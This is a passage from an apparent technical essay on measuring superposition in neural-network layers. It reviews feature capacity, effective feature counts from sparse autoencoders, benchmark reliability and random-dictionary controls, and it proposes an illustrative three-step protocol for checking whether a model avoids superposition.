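where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that overlaps no other has a capacity of 1, and overlap lowers it. The capacities of a layer's features can't add up to more than m. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a capacity of 0.4, for a total of 2. A superposition-free layer is one in which every represented feature has a capacity of 1.

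Capacity can be calculated exactly, but only if the list of features is already known. As with the packing degree, its result for the coloured shapes changes when the list changes. It also doesn't show whether the features can be read out. Two features with directions +1 and −1 on one neuron have a capacity of ½ each, and so do two features that both have direction +1, although no decoder can tell the second pair apart.

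**Effective feature count.** Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features without a list. They train a sparse autoencoder and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective count is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 8 if eight latents have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 if one latent has nearly all of it. Under this test, a model has superposition if F divided by the number of neurons is above 1.

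One test of the method used 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into 5 neurons. The count from the autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with the count from the networks' true weights. Another test varied the dictionary size from 32 to 1,024 latents on networks with 64 neurons. As the dictionary grew, the count levelled off with a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1 but kept growing with a penalty of 0.01. With a penalty of 10, the features disappeared. The result therefore holds across dictionary sizes if the penalty is right, but no language model has a known count that could be used to choose the penalty. For one early layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, the paper gives an effective count of 5,600 in one place and about 10,000 in another.

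Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks only under identical settings, because the absolute counts depend on the autoencoder. That advice is hard to follow here because if an ordinary layer has 1,000 neurons and its counterpart has 8,000, identical settings could mean 16,000 latents for both or 16 latents per neuron for both.

The count also gives little weight to rare features, by design. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons has 100 common features that make up 90% of the total activation, and 900 rare ones that share the other 10%. The effective count is about 172, or 1.7 per neuron. If the network lost all 900 rare features, the count would fall to 100 and the layer would appear to have no superposition. Something like this may have happened when they trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The effective count fell by up to half, but accuracy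 also fell. They suggest that the networks had lost less essential features.

Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024), cited by Bereska and colleagues, treat latents as a code for the activations and look for the best balance between accurate reconstruction and a short description. This could give a principled way to choose the dictionary size. A larger dictionary takes more bits to write down, but it can shorten the description of each input.

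For the coloured shapes, each list needs log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, to specify which of the nine inputs occurred. If every number takes 8 bits, each direction takes 48, so the six-item list is shorter. The usual sparsity penalties favour the nine-item list. A list of four directions and a fixed offset is shorter than both, at 240 bits, but few people would choose it because it describes every shape as a red circle plus corrections.

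The best dictionary size also depends on the amount of data. In a layer of 512 neurons, storing a direction at 8 bits per coordinate takes 4,096 bits. Suppose a feature occurs on one input in a million, and a latent for it saves one bit each time. Over eight billion inputs the latent saves 8,000 bits, so adding it shortens the total description. Over one billion it saves only 1,000, so adding it makes the description longer. Description length can therefore rank dictionaries, but the size n it selects grows with the sample unless the sample size is fixed.

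Gao and colleagues measure circuit size by counting parts of the network itself rather than features from a dictionary, so the choice of dictionary can't affect the result. They average the number of edges (nonzero weights) in the smallest circuits that reach a loss of 0.15 on their 20 tasks.

However, circuit size depends on the choice of axes, whereas superposition doesn't. Suppose two features have a channel each, and a different later neuron reads each channel, which makes two edges. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees creates no superposition, but each neuron then has to read both channels, which makes four edges. A dense model could therefore have larger circuits without any more superposition. The 20 tasks are also simple, so they barely test rare knowledge.

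Shi and colleagues describe a method by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) that bears on whether a count can stay stable when the number of available pieces changes. The method divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces that add up to the original. It trains the pieces so that, for any input, removing any combination of those marked unimportant should leave the output unchanged. On a four-layer language model, roughly 6,500 to 7,000 pieces stayed in use as the number available ranged from about 19,000 to 156,000. By contrast, in transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate what a layer computes, the number of latents in use grew with dictionary size.

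This is the kind of stability a definite target needs, and it is better evidence that such a target exists than anything from sparse autoencoders. But a piece of the weights is not a feature, so counting the pieces does not give n. Bushnaq and colleagues also found that removing some supposedly unimportant pieces changed the output drastically, and nobody outside the team has yet audited the method.

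### What existing benchmarks can certify

The standard benchmark for autoencoders is SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025), where a Matryoshka design ranked first on five of eight measures. The sparse probing score tests whether a few latents are enough to classify a text, for example by language. The automated interpretability score tests whether a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it is active. The RAVEL score tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others.

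SAEBench's scores all compare dictionaries for a given language model. They don't compare two language models or count a layer's features, so no SAEBench result could show that a model is free of superposition. At most, the benchmark could help choose the dictionary that produces the feature list.

Sparse autoencoder benchmarks are not yet reliable enough for such a test, judging by the audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). One check scored the same dictionary five times with different random seeds. For automated interpretability, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. Another benchmark, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the latents most relevant to one class and checks that related classes are unaffected. At one setting, its threshold was 0.083, and the score itself was only 0.094.

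Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka designs with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different design scored best for each seed. Choosing a dictionary by such a score would be close to choosing at random, and the feature list would depend on that choice.

The most worrying result came from artificial data with known features. Chanin built a perfect dictionary for 4,096 of the features, with exactly the right directions and values, but a score called spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Sparse probing agreed much better with the truth, but its scores levelled off too early. Almost every trained dictionary was more than 99% accurate at the usual setting, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A dictionary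 can therefore score almost perfectly on sparse probing and still contain substantially wrong features. Chanin recommends abandoning targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, and concedes that even the scores that pass every check might be wrong on language models, where the true features are unknown.

### Random dictionaries

A dictionary with mostly random directions makes a useful control. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real language models with either the latents' directions or the encoder frozen at random starting values, or with the directions allowed to move only a little from those values.

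| Score | Control | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| RAVEL | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If the noise thresholds from the audit also apply to these dictionaries, the gap in automated interpretability is real but small, and the gap in sparse probing is within the noise. With five latents per probe, training helped more, by 3% to 8% of the trained score.

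The controls show that these scores can't confirm that a feature list is correct, because lists with almost unrelated directions score about the same. The controls still had trained thresholds and other parts, so they don't show that training achieves nothing.

Makelov and colleagues ran a more demanding test on GPT-2, using the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. They changed a few latents and checked whether the model behaved as if the prompt had been different. A dictionary with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Tests that change latents and check the model's behaviour therefore look more promising than tests that only describe latents, although this one covers a single task whose relevant properties were known in advance.

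### Data with a known list

With artificial data, researchers can compare results directly with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with a more general one. Features differ widely in frequency, and their occurrences are correlated. The paper recommends dictionaries with 4,096 latents on the premise that real dictionaries always have fewer latents than there are true features, which assumes that a true number of features exists.

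The best autoencoders had an average F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting their matching features. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information needed to detect those features was present. One design, which picks its latents one at a time, reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. As the researchers increased the overlap between features, its reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse. Better reconstruction can therefore come from exploiting interference instead of finding features.

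A dictionary with the right number of latents can also fail to recover the features. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues also generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents. Two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A different design found 99.9% of them in the same setting. Anyone who used only the popular designs would wrongly conclude that the data had no recoverable list of features.

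A method that fails on synthetic data like this is unlikely to work on a language model, because each feature in the data lies along a single direction by construction. Success would be weaker evidence, since real features may not be linear and nobody knows how many features or how much correlation to build in, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. As with the toy models, the data have a single correct list of features only because someone specified that list when creating them.

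### A misreading with known features

A result can be hard to interpret even when all the features are known. In work on compressed computation, Braun and colleagues knew all 100 features and had a baseline without superposition. They took the lower loss as a sign of extra computation, but it depended on a fixed random embedding that had slightly mixed the features in the training target.

Shi and colleagues explain that Bhagat and colleagues exposed the mixing by rewriting the task as

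y = ReLU(f) + Mf,

where f is the list of feature values and M records how much the embedding's directions overlap. The network could lower its loss by fitting the linear term Mf, which has nothing to do with computing extra ReLUs. The advantage was largest when the mixing had a scale of about 0.03. The trained weights were also concentrated in the 50 strongest directions of M. A network built by hand on this principle reproduced the general pattern, though not the full advantage.

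Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim needed much more than a lower loss to show that their network shared neurons. They checked how evenly the errors were spread by dividing their standard deviation by their average. This ratio is 1 for a network that computes half of its features perfectly and drops the rest. They found a ratio of 0.999 under squared error but below 0.05 with higher powers, so in the latter case the network wasn't dropping any features. When they copied the pattern of neuron activity for one feature onto the neurons that served another, the strongest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tested. Finally, a three-number description of the weights came within a factor of 1.13 of the trained network's loss, while simpler baselines had losses 26 to 56 times as high.

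It took three studies, all involving the same senior researcher, to settle what a network with 50 neurons was doing. For a benchmark, the baseline, the target and the mechanism therefore all need checking.

### A protocol in three steps

The following protocol combines these requirements. It is an inference from the literature, not a published benchmark, and all its numbers are illustrative.

**Step 1: test the procedure on data with a known list.** One researcher generates activations from 16,000 features and builds three layers:

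- 768 neurons that store all 16,000 features in superposition,
- 16,000 neurons with one feature each, and
- 768 neurons that store only the 768 most common features, one each.

A second researcher, who doesn't know which layer is which, runs the feature-listing procedure with dictionaries of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents. The procedure passes if, at every dictionary size, it finds about 16,000, 16,000 and 768 features in the three layers, with at least 95% of the directions correct, and if a dictionary with frozen random directions fails. The third layer is included to expose measures that count forgetting as the removal of superposition.

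The test should also include data that two lists describe equally well, such as the coloured shapes. The procedure should return both lists for these data. If it confidently returns only one, it has a built-in preference that would look like a discovery when the procedure is run on a real model.

Today's autoencoders would probably fail at this step. Since the list exists by construction, a failure would count against the procedure and leave open whether the target is well defined.

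The second step is to test it on a language model with planted features. The researchers add text about 1,000 invented people to the training data, mentioning each person between a thousand and a million times. They give each person a profession and a home town, so that some properties form hierarchies. They know when each property is present, but not whether the model has learned it or how it stores it.

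Experiments on chess models show that the planted test needs two controls. The first is to use probes to confirm that the model learned each person. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on models that had learned from game records, where the state of the board supplies known properties. The dictionaries missed many of these properties, but even probes given the correct labels did poorly on some strategic concepts, so the model may not have represented them well. The second control is a version of the test in which names alone don't give the answer away, because scores can also overstate what dictionaries capture. Dictionaries for an early layer scored 0.52 at reconstructing the board, but only 0.01 when the test ignored pieces still on their starting squares.

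Suppose the probes confirm 900 of the people. The results could then be:

| Result | What it would count for or against |
|---|---|
| The procedure returns one unit for each of at least 850 people at every dictionary size, and editing a unit changes only the answers about that person | For a definite list, at least for features like these |
| The units split or merge as the dictionary grows, but interventions show that the model uses one direction per person | Against the procedure |
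| Interventions show that some later layers use "physicist from Lyon" as one unit, while others use "physicist" and "from Lyon" separately | Against a single list |

The planted people also give a rough estimate of how many features the procedure misses. If it finds 95% of them along with 40,000 other features, the layer may have about 42,000 of these other features in total. This assumes that natural features are as easy to find as planted ones, which is probably optimistic.

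The researchers also have to examine whatever the list leaves out and judge it by its effect on behaviour, not its size. Shi and colleagues describe 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues that split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, the smaller of which held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. When Gurnee's team swapped the smaller part between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the larger part. This result comes from proprietary models and one task, but it shows that a leftover of a few per cent can't be dismissed as noise.

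In step 3, the researchers compare pairs of models trained on the same text, one ordinary and one designed to avoid superposition. They apply the list from the ordinary model to both. The table shows three hypothetical models with the same number of nonzero weights.

| | Ordinary model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.000 | 2.004 | 2.004 |
| Accuracy on the rarest planted facts | 60% | 59% | 12% |
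| Listed features still represented | 42,000 | 41,800 | 22,000 |
| Share of these that overlap others | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Nonzero weights | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Operations per token | 1 billion | 50 billion | 1 billion |

To decide whether the differences matter, the team trains five ordinary models from different seeds. Chanin uses about 3.9 standard deviations as the smallest reliable difference between two single scores, when the standard deviation comes from five runs. If the five losses have a standard deviation of 0.002, the threshold is about 0.008, so a difference of 0.004 could be chance. Noise raises this threshold and makes the test easier to pass, so the team should also state in advance the largest difference in loss it would accept, and train enough models to detect a difference of that size.

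If the resource is nonzero weights, Model A has removed nearly all of the overlap without a detectable loss of capability. If the resource is operations on ordinary hardware, that claim is false, because Model A needs 50 times as many. Model B has the same average loss as Model A, but it avoids superposition by no longer representing some features. An effective count or feature capacity calculated only on the remaining features could give both models equally good scores.

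The comparison so far depends on one list of features. To test whether the target is well defined, the team repeats the comparison with other lists that passed the first two steps, such as one from a dictionary four times as large. If Model A's overlap is about 2% on every list, the choice of list makes no practical difference to the verdict, even if the lists differ in length. If the overlap is 2% on a list of 42,000 features and 35% on a list of 150,000, Model A is nearly free of superposition relative to the shorter list but not the longer one.
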